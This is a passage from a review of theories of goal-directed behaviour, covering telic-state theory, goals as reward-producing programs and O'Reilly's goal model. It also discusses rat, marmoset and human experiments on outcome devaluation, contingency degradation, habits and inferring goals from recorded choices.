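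The agent still needs a rule for choosing between goals, and one option is to choose the goal on which it is making the most learning progress. If its success rate has recently risen from 20 to 40 per cent on one goal and from 95 to 96 per cent on a second, and has stayed at zero on a third, it should practise the first. This rule resembles Gershman's proposal to choose goals by expected prediction error. The same regress arises, although for an artificial agent the regress ends with the designer who chose the rule.

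Amir and colleagues want to avoid assuming a list of states, but a goal such as "be at the end of the left arm" still requires one. Goals expressed in language can be more varied, but the agent must still be able to recognise when it has achieved one.

### Goals as programs

People often invent goals more complicated than reaching a particular place. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) propose that such a goal is like a short computer program that takes a record of behaviour and returns a score.

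The researchers asked people to explore a virtual child's bedroom full of toys and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. In one participant's game, the player threw a ball against a wall and scored one point each time they caught or touched it afterwards. The researchers translated each game into a programming language, with sections for how to play and how to score, and optional sections for preparing the room and ending the game.

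To score the wall game, the program has to track each throw through four stages: the player holds the ball, the ball is in flight, it touches a wall, and the player holds or touches it again. A catch earns a point only if the ball hit the wall on the way, so the program has to record whether it did. In this respect the approach comes close to what Amir and colleagues want, because the goal determines what the player must keep track of. But the researchers supply the basic terms, such as "holding" and "in motion".

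The final collection contained 98 games. The five most common components accounted for 47.5 per cent of all uses, while 63 of the 126 components appeared only once. The games also reflected common sense about objects. People usually threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates new games. It learned to distinguish the human games from randomly damaged versions, using 89 features of each program. It then repeatedly altered and recombined programs, keeping a varied set of those that scored well. A separate group of 100 people gave 892 evaluations without knowing which games came from the model.

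Some of the model's games had the same general structure as a human game. Evaluators rated these similarly to the human games on all seven measures, including fun, creativity and how human-like they seemed. Other games had structures that no participant had used. One, for example, awarded points for stacking blocks but deducted four points for every golf ball that landed in a bin. On a five-point scale, evaluators rated the games in this second group about 1.4 points lower than the human games for being human-like and 1.0 lower for fun.

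The similar ratings do not prove that the two kinds of game were equally good. The estimated gap in human-likeness was 0.2 points, but given its margin of error, the true gap could be around 0.7. Agreement among evaluators was also fairly low.

The selection of games favoured the theory too. Participants had to provide a scoring system, so every game already had the form that the theory attributes to goals. In their preprint, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) also report removing 22 games, including six that were unclear or incomplete and two that were too complex to model. They argue that any goal can have a score, since one can award points for achieving it, but concede that a goal such as doing well in school is hard to write as a program.

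The study suggests that people create goals by recombining familiar parts, which partly explains where new goals come from. The study does not explain why a person would choose one game over another or how they would learn to play it well. The model searches for games that resemble those people have already made, and Davidson and colleagues leave motives such as curiosity or learning progress to future work.

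### Selecting a goal and holding on to it

The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly is more interested in what happens after an animal or person has chosen a goal. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues propose that the brain alternates between selecting a goal and pursuing it, and that it values things differently in each phase.

When selecting a goal, the brain carefully weighs benefits and drawbacks. Once it has committed to a goal, progress towards that goal releases dopamine and becomes the main source of reward. The person holds the goal until they reach it or until a persistent lack of progress makes them give it up. Having no active goal is unpleasant, so they soon start looking for another.

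A goal in this theory has three linked parts: an outcome that matters to the animal, a way of perceiving progress, and a plan of action. Hunger is therefore not a goal in itself. It may lead the animal to select the goal of eating from a particular place, but the animal can also ignore its hunger while pursuing something else. O'Reilly and colleagues add an emotional test for goals. Reaching a goal brings satisfaction, obstruction brings frustration, and abandoning the goal brings disappointment.

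O'Reilly, in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, links the parts of a goal to different regions at the front of the brain. The orbitofrontal cortex tracks the desired outcome, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex maintains the plan. The anterior cingulate cortex weighs the outcome's value against the effort and other drawbacks. These regions influence one another until they settle on a compatible combination.

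A simulated rat called Emery illustrates the process. It lives in a maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables in four different places. Any of these may be unpleasant; the meat, for example, may be rotten. On each run, Emery has two needs, such as water and vitamins. It chooses one target, keeps to that choice as it approaches, and receives a burst of simulated dopamine whenever it gets closer.

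The theory attributes procrastination to this caution. Because stopping is hard after starting, the brain has a high threshold for committing to a goal, and a dull task does not meet it until a deadline makes the task matter more. People then often find the task less unpleasant than they expected, because progress has become rewarding. However, some people prefer to do difficult tasks first, which O'Reilly attributes to the wish to escape the burden of an unfinished task. That may be right, but because the theory can explain both delay and haste, it needs to predict which will occur.

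Much of the case for two systems of value rests on everyday observations, such as how hard it is to stop playing a computer game. Persistence alone is weak evidence for two systems. A rat halfway to a pellet has only half the effort left, so an ordinary reward maximiser would also have more reason to continue than it had to start. A better experiment would offer the same new alternative to two rats at the same distance from the pellet, only one of which had already committed to reaching it. O'Reilly's theory predicts that the committed rat will be less willing to switch.

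In O'Reilly's account, goals start from biological needs, which include social connection as well as food and water. These needs determine which outcomes matter, while circumstances and available plans determine which of the competing goals becomes active. He acknowledges that how a particular goal becomes active may be too complex to explain in detail.

### Comparison with telic-state theory

Amir and colleagues argue that theories based on homeostasis, curiosity and similar motives each single out one kind of goal, whereas telic-state theory describes how any goal shapes experience. Some of these theories fit easily into telic-state theory. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, for example, ranks experience distributions by how close they keep the body to its set points, as long as the observations include the body's condition. Active inference fits less well because it favours novelty, which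 depends on what the agent already knows. A policy may become less attractive once the agent has nothing left to learn from it, so the preference ordering would have to change as the agent learned.

Unlike a theory with set points, a theory that allows any preference ordering is too general to predict that a rat will stop eating at a certain point.

| Theory | Are states given in advance? | Can goals change without relearning? | What has been tested on animals? |
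|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic reinforcement learning | Yes, including bodily levels | Yes, if the animal predicts outcomes and recalculates their reward | It explains earlier experiments on temperature, thirst and feeding; the 2014 paper lists further predictions |
| Learned set points | Yes, including positions on learned scales such as status | Yes in principle, by adopting a new set point | The zoo task tested people; the evidence from birds is hard to fit |
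| Active inference | Yes, in the grid simulations | Yes, by replacing the preferred distribution and planning again | The grid study tested only simulated agents |
| Goal-conditioned and autotelic learning | Yes, usually | Yes, for goals similar to those already practised | The work described here concerns artificial agents |
| Reward-producing programs | Partly; the goal adds what the player must remember | A new program can score behaviour at once, but the theory has no rule for learning to play | The study tested people |
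| O'Reilly's model | Yes, as sensory features and possible targets | Yes, if a suitable plan exists, but commitment delays the change | It draws on brain research in animals; Emery is a simulation |
| Telic-state theory | No, but observations and actions are | New telic states follow at once, but the policy must still adjust | Amir and colleagues reinterpret earlier findings and offer new predictions |

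## Experiments that test whether animals act for goals

A rat may press a lever to get pellets, or it may press whenever it sees the lever because pressing has been rewarded before. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine distinguish these cases by two criteria for goal-directed action: knowledge of the outcome and sensitivity to its current value. In *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe these as a belief and a desire.

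Experimenters can separately change how attractive a food pellet is to a rat and whether getting it depends on pressing a lever. In outcome devaluation, they make the pellet less attractive, but pressing the lever has the same effect as before. In contingency degradation, they deliver the pellet whether or not the rat presses, without changing how attractive it is.

### Making the outcome less attractive

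In a 1981 experiment that Perez and Dickinson describe, Christopher Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain. The rats got the other kind free, whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the kind they had earned, and for others it was the free kind. When the experimenters returned the lever, the rats that refused the earned pellets pressed less than the rats that refused the free ones. Both groups had pressed for food and both had been ill, so the difference suggests that the rats connected pressing with a particular kind of pellet.

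The lever delivered no pellets during this test. If it had, even a rat that did not know what the lever produced could have learned to stop pressing. A model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower its estimate for pressing from 1 to 0.35 after ten worthless pellets. Without pellets, the rat can rely only on what it learned earlier. Pressing also declines when food stops coming, even if the rat still wants it, so the evidence is the difference between the groups, not the decline itself.

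Many experimenters devalue a food by feeding it to the animal beforehand, which is less drastic than making the animal ill. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes rats that had learned two actions for two different foods. After eating as much as they liked of one food, the rats preferred the action that had earned the other. A general loss of appetite would not explain this preference, because it would have reduced both actions.

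Perez and Dickinson cite similar results in monkeys and people. These species are all mammals, so the results don't show whether other animals, such as bees, would pass the same tests.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes contingency degradation as a test of whether an animal is sensitive to the relationship between an action and its consequences. That relationship involves the probability of the outcome given the action and its probability without the action. If the two are equal, the action does not change how likely the outcome is.

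Perez and Dickinson describe a 1998 experiment by Balleine and Dickinson in which each lever press had a 0.05 probability of producing food. The experimenters then began to deliver food with the same probability in every second without a press. For some rats the free food was the same as the earned food, and for others it was different:

| Condition | With a press | In a second without a press |
|---|---|---|
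| Training | Earned food, 0.05 | Nothing |
| Same free food | Earned food, 0.05 | Earned food, 0.05 |
| Different free food | Earned food, 0.05 | Other food, 0.05 |

The rats pressed less when the free food was the same as the food they earned by pressing than when it was different. Eating free food takes time, which could reduce pressing by itself, but rats in both conditions had free food to eat. Only those given a different free food could still influence what they got by pressing. Griffiths and colleagues describe a version in which each rat had a lever and a chain, one for sucrose and one for pellets. When one of the foods also came free, the rats cut back on the action that earned it.

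Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling one's world*, adapted the test for marmosets, which touched a shape on a screen for fruit juice. In one example, a touch produced strawberry juice with a probability of 0.1, and free strawberry juice arrived with a probability of 0.067. The monkeys responded less in sessions where the free juice was the same flavour as the earned juice than in sessions where it was different. Free juice of a different flavour did not reliably reduce responding.

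The free juice weakened the contingency but did not remove it. If the juice came only in seconds without a response, a marmoset that responded in every second of a 12-minute session would have received about 72 rewards, and one that never responded about 48. Without free juice, the totals would have been 72 and 0. The monkeys may have judged that the smaller gain was not worth the effort, which would still show that they were sensitive to the effects of their actions.

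A decline in pressing during degradation does not by itself show that an animal knows what its action causes. A model-free learner that stores one value for pressing and another for doing something else would also press less, because free pellets raise the value of doing something else. The effect of the food's identity is harder to explain this way, because a single stored number cannot distinguish between two equally rewarding foods.

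Alcaraz, Fresno and colleagues (2018), in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, added a final choice between two actions with no food available, and gave the same rats a devaluation test. Rats that received only saline passed both tests. Other rats received a drug that inhibited neurons running from part of the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex. These rats reduced the degraded action while food was arriving but treated the two actions alike once it stopped, so they could adjust to feedback but could not later use what they had learned from it.

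When Alcaraz and colleagues inhibited neurons running in the opposite direction, the rats failed the devaluation test but passed the final contingency test. Stayte, Dhungana and colleagues (2021), in *Parafascicular Thalamic and Orbitofrontal Cortical Inputs to Striatum Represent States*, review the reverse pattern, in which damage to another part of the thalamus impairs performance on contingency degradation tests but not on devaluation tests. The two criteria therefore depend on partly separate processes, so an animal that passes one test may fail the other.

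### Planning from a model or relying on stored values

The standard explanation of devaluation is that goal-directed actions come from model-based planning and habits come from stored values, which do not update until the animal tries the action again. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) proposes that planning is more accurate but slower, so it is worth the time only while the stored values are unreliable. The paper simulates an agent that presses a lever and then enters a food tray for a reward of 1, until the food becomes poisonous and its value drops to −1. If the agent trains for longer before the poisoning, its stored values become reliable enough for it to stop planning, and its pressing does not adjust to the food's new value.

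Contingency degradation also requires the animal to update its model. Stayte and colleagues argue that the rat keeps what it learned in training, a state in which only pressing brings pellets, and adds a second state in which other behaviour brings them too. The rat must then infer which state it is in. They draw on a related experiment in which two levers swapped outcomes and rats remembered both arrangements. On this view, a rat that keeps pressing may have inferred the wrong state.

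### Learning the value of food in a new condition

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food does not necessarily press more as soon as it is hungry. Balleine showed this in 1992, in experiments that Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) summarise in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*. Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a new food, then made them hungry and tested them without food. They pressed more than before only if they had already eaten this food while hungry. Likewise, rats trained when hungry pressed less after losing their hunger only if they had already eaten the food when full.

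Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. The animal learns how good an outcome is in a particular condition by tasting it in that condition. Lopez and Paredes-Olay tested whether this also applies to an increase in thirst. For six days, their rats alternated between free access to water and 22.5 hours without it. Half of the rats tasted a flavoured sugar or starch solution only on days when they were thirsty, and the other half only on days when they were not. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while they had plenty of water. After two more tastings in the same conditions, the researchers tested half of each group while thirsty and the other half while not thirsty, with the solution absent.

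Combining two experiments gave four groups of seven rats. Those that had tasted the solution when thirsty and were thirsty again in the test pressed the lever more than the rest. Rats that were thirsty in the test but had tasted the solution only when they had plenty of water pressed no more than rats that were not thirsty. The crucial interaction between thirst at tasting and thirst at testing was only just statistically significant. When the lever began to deliver the solution again, both thirsty groups pressed at a high rate, so the rats that had not responded to thirst in the test were able to.

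In a further experiment, each rat had two levers, each for a different solution. It had tasted one solution when thirsty and the other when not. Given a choice while thirsty, the rats favoured the lever for the solution they had tasted when thirsty. General excitement cannot explain this preference, because it would have affected pressing on both levers.

A planner can show the same pattern if it stores a separate value for each combination of outcome and need. A rat that has never tasted sucrose when thirsty has no stored value for that combination, so it uses the value it learned when it was not thirsty.

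Experimenters get similar results when they devalue food by making the animals ill. Balleine and Dickinson gave rats a single session of pressing for sucrose and then made them ill. The rats pressed less in a later test only if they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats changed their choices without this second tasting.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, traced the disagreement to how close each action was to the food. In the earlier experiments the rats had to press a lever and then push a panel to reach the sucrose. Rescorla's rats did not have to push a panel, so the lever press or chain pull was their last action before the food.

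To test this explanation, Balleine and colleagues taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sucrose as the reward, eight rats immediately received an injection that made them ill, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats were made ill immediately, and half then tasted the sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

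Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions close to food depend on an automatic process like the one that made Pavlov's dogs salivate, while actions further from it depend on the value the animal has experienced. This explains both sets of results, and it means that a rat can fail a devaluation test without having formed a habit, because it may not yet have learned that the food has become worse.

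### Does repetition produce habits?

In 1982, Adams reported that rats became insensitive to devaluation after extended training. Several groups later found the same, and many accounts of habit treat it as established. Perez and Dickinson list exceptions, including rats that remained sensitive throughout 20 sessions of training.

*On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports one of the clearest exceptions. Forty-four rats pressed a lever for alcohol, earning it after three presses on average. After 50 sessions, and again after at least 100, they pressed less in a test if they had just had access to alcohol. Some rats became less sensitive to this prior access over time and others more sensitive, but the group as a whole did not form a habit.

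*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) notes that many other studies failed to find habits after extensive training. In one, each rat could perform two actions that earned different foods. Training with two actions may help preserve goal-directed control, because the rat has to keep track of which action brings which food.

Sensitivity to devaluation may not steadily rise or fall with more training. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training. The rats were sensitive to devaluation after 8 days, but not after 2 or 16. Repetition can hardly explain the insensitivity after only 2 days.

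The way a trial begins also affects sensitivity to devaluation. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. Rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but insensitive after six. This fits the idea that a habit is a response to a cue, since the lever's insertion was an unusually clear cue. It also suggests that the number of sessions is a poor predictor of habits.

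Habits have also been hard to induce reliably in people. In an influential 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, people pressed keys in response to patterns on a screen to earn M&M's or corn chips. One group trained for one session and another for six sessions over three days. Both groups then ate their fill of one snack, but only the group with more training kept pressing for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits, two of which repeated Tricomi's study.

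*The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) replaced the snacks with money and again found that extra training made no difference. Some researchers think this is because people form the habit so quickly that further training cannot strengthen it. *The evaluation of devaluation* instead argues that the devaluation procedure often fails to make the outcome undesirable, so people keep pressing because they still want it. Devaluing the outcome more thoroughly could distinguish these explanations, since people should then stop pressing unless they have formed a habit.

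### The correlation between pressing and reward

Dickinson proposed in 1985 that acting for a goal depends on the animal still noticing that pressing more brings more food, rather than on the amount of training. This idea came from a difference between two ways of scheduling food.

On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing a pellet. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. Perez and Dickinson describe the two relationships with these formulas:

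ratio: pellets per minute = n × presses per minute

interval: pellets per minute = presses per minute / (t × presses per minute + a)

Here n is the chance that a press earns a pellet, t is the average interval in minutes, and a is a constant. If n is 0.05 and t and a are both 1, a rat that presses 20 times a minute earns 1 pellet a minute on the ratio schedule and 0.95 on the interval schedule. If it presses twice as fast, it earns 2 on the ratio schedule but only 0.98 on the interval schedule.

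In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues paired each rat on an interval schedule with one on a ratio schedule, so that their presses had the same chance of producing food. The rats on the ratio schedule pressed less after devaluation, while those on the interval schedule did not. The result was the same when the experimenters matched the number of pellets per minute instead. The difference between the schedules is a problem for the standard model, in which the value of pressing depends on the probability that a press brings food.

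Perez and Dickinson turned the 1985 proposal into a model in which the animal divides recent time into short samples, counts the presses and pellets in each, and calculates the correlation between the two counts. In their simulations, the animal remembers 20 samples of 20 seconds each. In a simplified example with four samples, a rat that pressed 2, 4, 6 and 8 times and earned 0, 1, 1 and 2 pellets has a correlation of 0.95. A well-practised rat that pressed 7, 8, 8 and 9 times and earned 1, 0, 2 and 1 pellets has a correlation of zero. Its presses may be just as effective, but it varies its pressing too little to detect their effect.

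The correlation sets the strength of goal-directed control. A separate habit system strengthens pressing whenever food follows it, and the two strengths add up:

total strength = goal-directed strength (if the outcome still has value) + habit strength

In the simulations, goal-directed strength reaches about 0.4 by the third session of ratio training but is close to zero after the same amount of interval training. The strength under ratio training then falls with further sessions as the animal's pressing becomes steadier.

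The model also explains some of the exceptions. Rats that choose between two levers keep switching, so the number of presses on each lever keeps varying. These rats stay sensitive to devaluation even on interval schedules. Rats trained with pellets available at fixed intervals pause after each pellet and press faster as the next one approaches. They also stayed sensitive to devaluation after extended training, whereas rats trained with irregular intervals did not.

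Reproducing the 1983 results is not strong support for the model, because Perez and Dickinson used them to decide how the two systems combine. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate and reward rate*, an independent study, offers a better test. People responded more on ratio schedules even when the probability and rate of reward were matched, and they responded equally on two interval schedules with similar correlations but different reward probabilities. These results show that the correlation affects how much people respond, but not that it makes their responses goal-directed.

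The model might explain why the rats kept pressing for alcohol only while they wanted it, if their pressing remained variable for 100 sessions. But almost any result would fit the model if researchers calculated the correlation afterwards. A stricter test would measure each rat's correlation during training and use it to predict how that rat will respond to devaluation.

### What a failed test means

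Rats that press equally for a devalued and a valued food are not necessarily acting from habit, though researchers often conclude that they are. The devaluation may have been too weak, the rats may not have tasted the food in its new condition, or they may never have learned which action produced it. Duan and colleagues likewise caution that an animal that keeps responding after contingency degradation need not be acting from habit.

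Experimenters can rule out some of these explanations. Alcaraz and colleagues let their rats choose between the two foods after the devaluation test, and all groups ate more of the food they had not been fed beforehand, so the devaluation had worked even in rats whose actions did not reflect it. To check whether rats know what an action produces, an experimenter can devalue the outcome, let the rats taste it again, and see whether the action declines.

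Small samples make non-significant results harder to interpret. In the first experiment by Alcaraz and colleagues, seven rats given saline showed a statistically significant devaluation effect (p = 0.03), but seven rats given the drug did not (p = 0.15). The direct comparison between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), and Alcaraz and colleagues describe the impairment as mild, so these results do not establish that the drug abolished the effect.

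### Applying telic-state theory to the tests

Telic-state theory can describe both tests. The account below is an inference from its definitions, and Amir and colleagues might apply them differently.

Suppose a rat can press a lever for pellets or pull a chain for sucrose, each with a 0.05 chance of success, and likes both foods equally. If its goal is to get as much food as possible, every mixture of pressing and pulling belongs to the same telic state. Devaluing the pellets by letting the rat eat its fill of them changes its goal, which now ranks distributions only by how much sucrose they contain. Mostly pressing and mostly pulling then belong to different telic states, even though each action still has the same effect.

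The learning rule must then change the policy before the rat receives any more sucrose. Suppose the rat pulls the chain for half of its actions and aims for 0.04 sucrose rewards per action, which would require pulling the chain 80 per cent of the time. One full projection raises the share of chain pulls from 50 to only 50.8 per cent, and reaching 70 per cent takes more than fifty projections. Rats switch within a single test, so they would have to work through these steps mentally, using what they learned in training, which would make the telic rule a form of planning from a model.

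Contingency degradation changes what an animal's behaviour achieves without changing its goal. During training, a rat that presses the lever in 80 per cent of seconds gets 0.04 pellets per second, and one that presses in 20 per cent gets 0.01, so their policies belong to different telic states. Once a pellet is equally likely with or without a press, both rats get 0.05 pellets per second, and the two policies belong to the same telic state.

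That explains why the rat has no reason to press, but not why it presses less. If two policies are equally good, the learning rule doesn't favour switching from one to the other. To explain the drop in pressing, the goal must also include a preference for saving effort or for doing something else, such as exploring. A reward-based planner needs a similar addition.

The experiment with a different free food requires another addition to the theory. If the rat cared only about the total amount of food, pressing would again make no difference to its goal, and it should cut back just as much as when both foods are the same. The rats pressed more than that, so their goal must depend on which food they get, perhaps because they prefer variety. These additions are reasonable, but they do not follow from the theory.

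Habits are harder to explain. When devaluation changes a rat's goal, the theory provides a rule for moving the policy towards the new goal but doesn't predict when the rat will fail to apply it. The limit on how much an agent can change its policy cannot explain the difference between the groups in the 1983 experiment. Under that limit, a rat that presses at a high rate after long training might find it harder to stop, because reducing the chance of pressing in each second from 0.9 to 0.1 requires a change of 1.76 nats, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 requires 0.37. But when the two schedules delivered pellets at the same rate, the rats on the ratio schedule pressed more than those on the interval schedule and were still the ones that cut back.

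Incentive learning changes the goal itself, which poses a different problem for telic-state theory. The theory requires a complete preference ordering, but a rat that has never tasted sucrose when thirsty seems to have no preference yet about "sucrose when thirsty". The experiments suggest that the rat uses a value it learned in another condition and corrects it after tasting sucrose when thirsty. The theory has no rule for this kind of learning. Homeostatic reinforcement learning calculates reward from the animal's present need, so it must also explain why a new need does not affect the value the rat gives sucrose until the rat has tasted it in that state.

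The experiment with two actions in sequence is even harder to fit into either theory. If sucrose has fallen in the rat's preference ordering, the rat has no reason to pull the chain, since pulling is useful only as a step towards pressing the lever for sucrose. Yet the rats that had been ill pulled the chain as often as before, although they pressed the lever less. One could construct an ordering that favours pulling for its own sake, but one would then have to explain why tasting the sucrose again made the rats pull less.

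## Inferring rats' goals from recorded choices

In a devaluation experiment, the researcher changes what a rat wants and then watches what it does. Amir and colleagues instead took choices that rats had made in earlier experiments and looked for the goal that best fitted them. Theirs is the only analysis of animal data so far that uses telic-state theory.

### The odour-guided choice task

Matthew Roesch and colleagues introduced the task in 2006, and *Impact of Size and Delay on Neural Activity* (Roesch and Bryden, 2011) describes it in detail. When a light comes on, the rat pokes its nose into a central port and half a second later smells one of three odours. The first odour means that sugar water is available only in the left well, the second only in the right well, and the third in either well. Trials with the first two odours are forced trials, and those with the third are free trials.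 If the rat goes to the wrong well on a forced trial, it gets nothing.

Each session has four blocks of roughly 60 to 80 trials. In the first two blocks, both wells give one drop of sugar water, but one gives it after half a second and the other after one to seven seconds. In the last two blocks, both wells deliver after half a second, but one gives a single drop and the other two or three. The better side switches between the first and second blocks, and again between the third and fourth. The rats get no signal of any of these changes.

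On free trials, rats mostly chose the quicker or larger reward, and they soon switched when the better well changed sides. On forced trials, they were faster and more accurate when the odour directed them to the better well. Choosing the quicker drop did not earn them more sugar water, because the experimenters adjusted the pauses between trials so that the total time per trial was the same for quick and slow rewards.

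### A goal with three weights

Amir and colleagues write each session as a sequence of observations and actions, such as "left odour, poke left, long delay, wait for cue". They consider only goals that score a sequence in this way:

score = [β₁ × (big − small) + β₂ × (short − long) + β₃ × (right − left)] / number of trials

Here "big", "small", "short" and "long" are the numbers of times the rat got each kind of reward, and "right" and "left" are the numbers of pokes into each well. The weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ describe how much the rat cares about amount, delay and side. For instance, a negative β₃ means the rat prefers the left well.

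The score is called the goal alignment coefficient. For each rat, Amir and colleagues find the weights that make the total score over all its sessions as high as possible, subject to

β₁² + β₂² + β₃² = 1

Without this limit, one could double the score by doubling the weights.

For comparison, they paired each rat with a simulated one that was given the same odours and wells but went left or right at random, and fitted weights to its choices too. The real rats had significantly larger weights on amount and short delay, but not on side. Their alignment scores were also higher (p < 0.0001).

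The analysis tests a way of describing what rats prefer, but not the theory's account of how they learn. It ranks single sequences, which Amir and colleagues describe as a special case of ranking distributions, and does not use telic distance or the learning rule.

### What the fit measures

The best weights can be found without any search. They are the rat's three average differences, scaled so that their squares add up to one. The best score is the length of the unscaled differences:

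best score = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²)

Consider only the free trials, half of which fall in the blocks where the amounts differ. Suppose a rat picks the big reward 80 per cent of the time in those blocks, the quick reward 70 per cent of the time in the other blocks, and the right well on 52.5 per cent of all free trials. The table compares it with an animal that chose at random and happened to end up with small differences:

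| | Big − small | Short − long | Right − left | Best weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.82, 0.55, 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Random choices | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.53, −0.27, 0.80 | 0.04 |

The random animal has no goal, yet it gets a positive score and a weight of 0.80 on side. Any set of choices gets a positive score unless all three differences are zero, so a score is informative only when compared with another. The weights also don't measure how strong a preference is, since a rat whose differences were a tenth as large would get the same weights as the rat in the table.

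In the 2023 version of the analysis, Amir and colleagues added a check that used random weights, and real rats no longer scored higher than simulated ones. But these weights were as likely to be negative as positive, so the scores should average about zero however an animal behaves, and the check could hardly have given a different result.

That leaves the comparison between real and random choices. The simulated rats ignored the odours even on forced trials, so they were easy to outperform. The real rats' better performance shows that they got big and quick rewards more often than chance, which Roesch and Bryden had already reported from the choices themselves.

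### What the fitted goal leaves open

If the formula described what a rat wants, then with the weights in the table, a rat on a forced trial for the small reward would do better to go to the wrong well and get nothing. This is because every small reward lowers the score if β₁ is positive, but a trial without a reward leaves the count of amounts unchanged. Real rats don't do this. *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task* (Song, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) reports high accuracy on forced trials throughout each session, based on data from three experiments with the task. The fit does not reveal the problem because the method never has to predict what a rat will do on a given trial. Giving each outcome its own weight would solve it.

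The choice of candidate goals also limits the result. Amir and colleagues picked amount, delay and side because rats were known to show such preferences in this task. A rat that cared about something else, such as saving effort, would still get some combination of weights on these three goals.

Training also makes the rats' goals harder to infer. The rats in *Previous cocaine self-administration disrupts reward expectancy encoding in ventral striatum*, one of the experiments that Song and colleagues drew on, practised the task for about six weeks before the recordings. The task rewards rats with the same quantities that appear in the formula, so a rat with only stored values for the two wells would learn to choose the better one and get a high score. Distinguishing this habit from a goal-directed choice would require a devaluation test, which the analysis does not include.

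Nor does the result favour preference orderings over rewards, because the formula adds up an amount for each event, as an ordinary reward does.

Amir and colleagues also relate the score to reaction times and show the result for one rat. They treat the rat's score up to a given trial as its telic state at that point. The rat took longer to choose when its telic state was higher, but its reaction times did not correlate significantly with trial number.

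This correlation is hard to interpret. The score is an average over all the trials so far, so by trial 500 a single choice changes it by only about 0.002. A score that changes this slowly cannot explain why a rat hesitates on one trial and not on the next. Two measures that both drift over a long recording can also correlate by chance, and an ordinary significance test does not account for that. Finding the same correlation in most of the other rats would be much better evidence.

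### How rats divide up the same task

Song and colleagues, including Niv and Langdon, asked which situations rats tell apart in this task, a question more central to the theory. Each well gives the same rewards on forced trials as on free ones. A rat that knew this could use what it got on forced trials to decide where to go on free ones.

They compared two representations. In the four-state model, a correct forced choice and a free choice of the left well lead to the same state, so the rat learns one value for both. The six-state model has a separate state for each combination of odour and well. In both models, rats learn from reward prediction errors, discount delayed rewards, and may favour one side or repeat their last choice.

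Suppose the left well has been giving two drops and the right well one, and the rat's values have settled at 2 and 1. The wells then switch, and the rat makes three forced trials to each side. With a learning rate of 0.25, a four-state rat's shared values change to 1.42 for left and 1.58 for right, so it will tend to go right on its next free trial. A six-state rat will tend to go left, because forced trials don't change its free-trial values, which are still 2 and 1.

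The data came from 22 rats and 322 sessions. The six-state model fitted much better than the four-state model, scoring 1,211 points lower (standard error 78) on WAIC, a measure of predictive accuracy on which lower is better. Models that mixed the two representations improved on the six-state model only slightly. A simpler analysis also supported the six-state model, finding that the number of correct forced trials since a rat's last mistake on a free trial did not help to predict whether it would get the next free trial right.

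The four-state model fitted only one rat's choices better than the six-state model did. Rats that relied more on the shared four-state representation earned more reward (r = 0.64), but in simulations the gain was only about 0.05 drops per trial, so the rats had little reason to learn it. Song and colleagues add that this representation may be harder to form, because it depends on the combination of odour and well.

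These results support the complaint behind telic-state theory that experimenters cannot assume an animal divides up a task as they do. But a comparison of standard reward-learning models established this, so the standard approach can test a state representation as well as presuppose one.

They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that an animal's goal determines which differences it ignores. In the three-weight formula, two drops from the left well count the same after either odour that allows them, yet most rats learned about the two cases separately. This does not refute the theory, because telic states group whole ways of behaving and do not specify how a rat should store what it knows about each well, but it means that one cannot infer a rat's working representation from its goal.

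### Inferring rewards from mice in a labyrinth

Researchers who prefer to keep rewards in their theories can infer them from behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning. This method looks for the rewards that would make an animal's recorded actions most probable. The researcher supplies the states and assumes that the animal usually, but not always, takes the action with the highest value. This assumption gives every action a probability, so the researcher can fit the rewards to some runs and test them on others, which the goal alignment coefficient does not allow.

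Several groups have applied the method to the same recordings of mice moving freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 nodes, or positions. For ten thirsty mice, one node had a port that gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten mice had not been deprived of water, and their labyrinth had no port.

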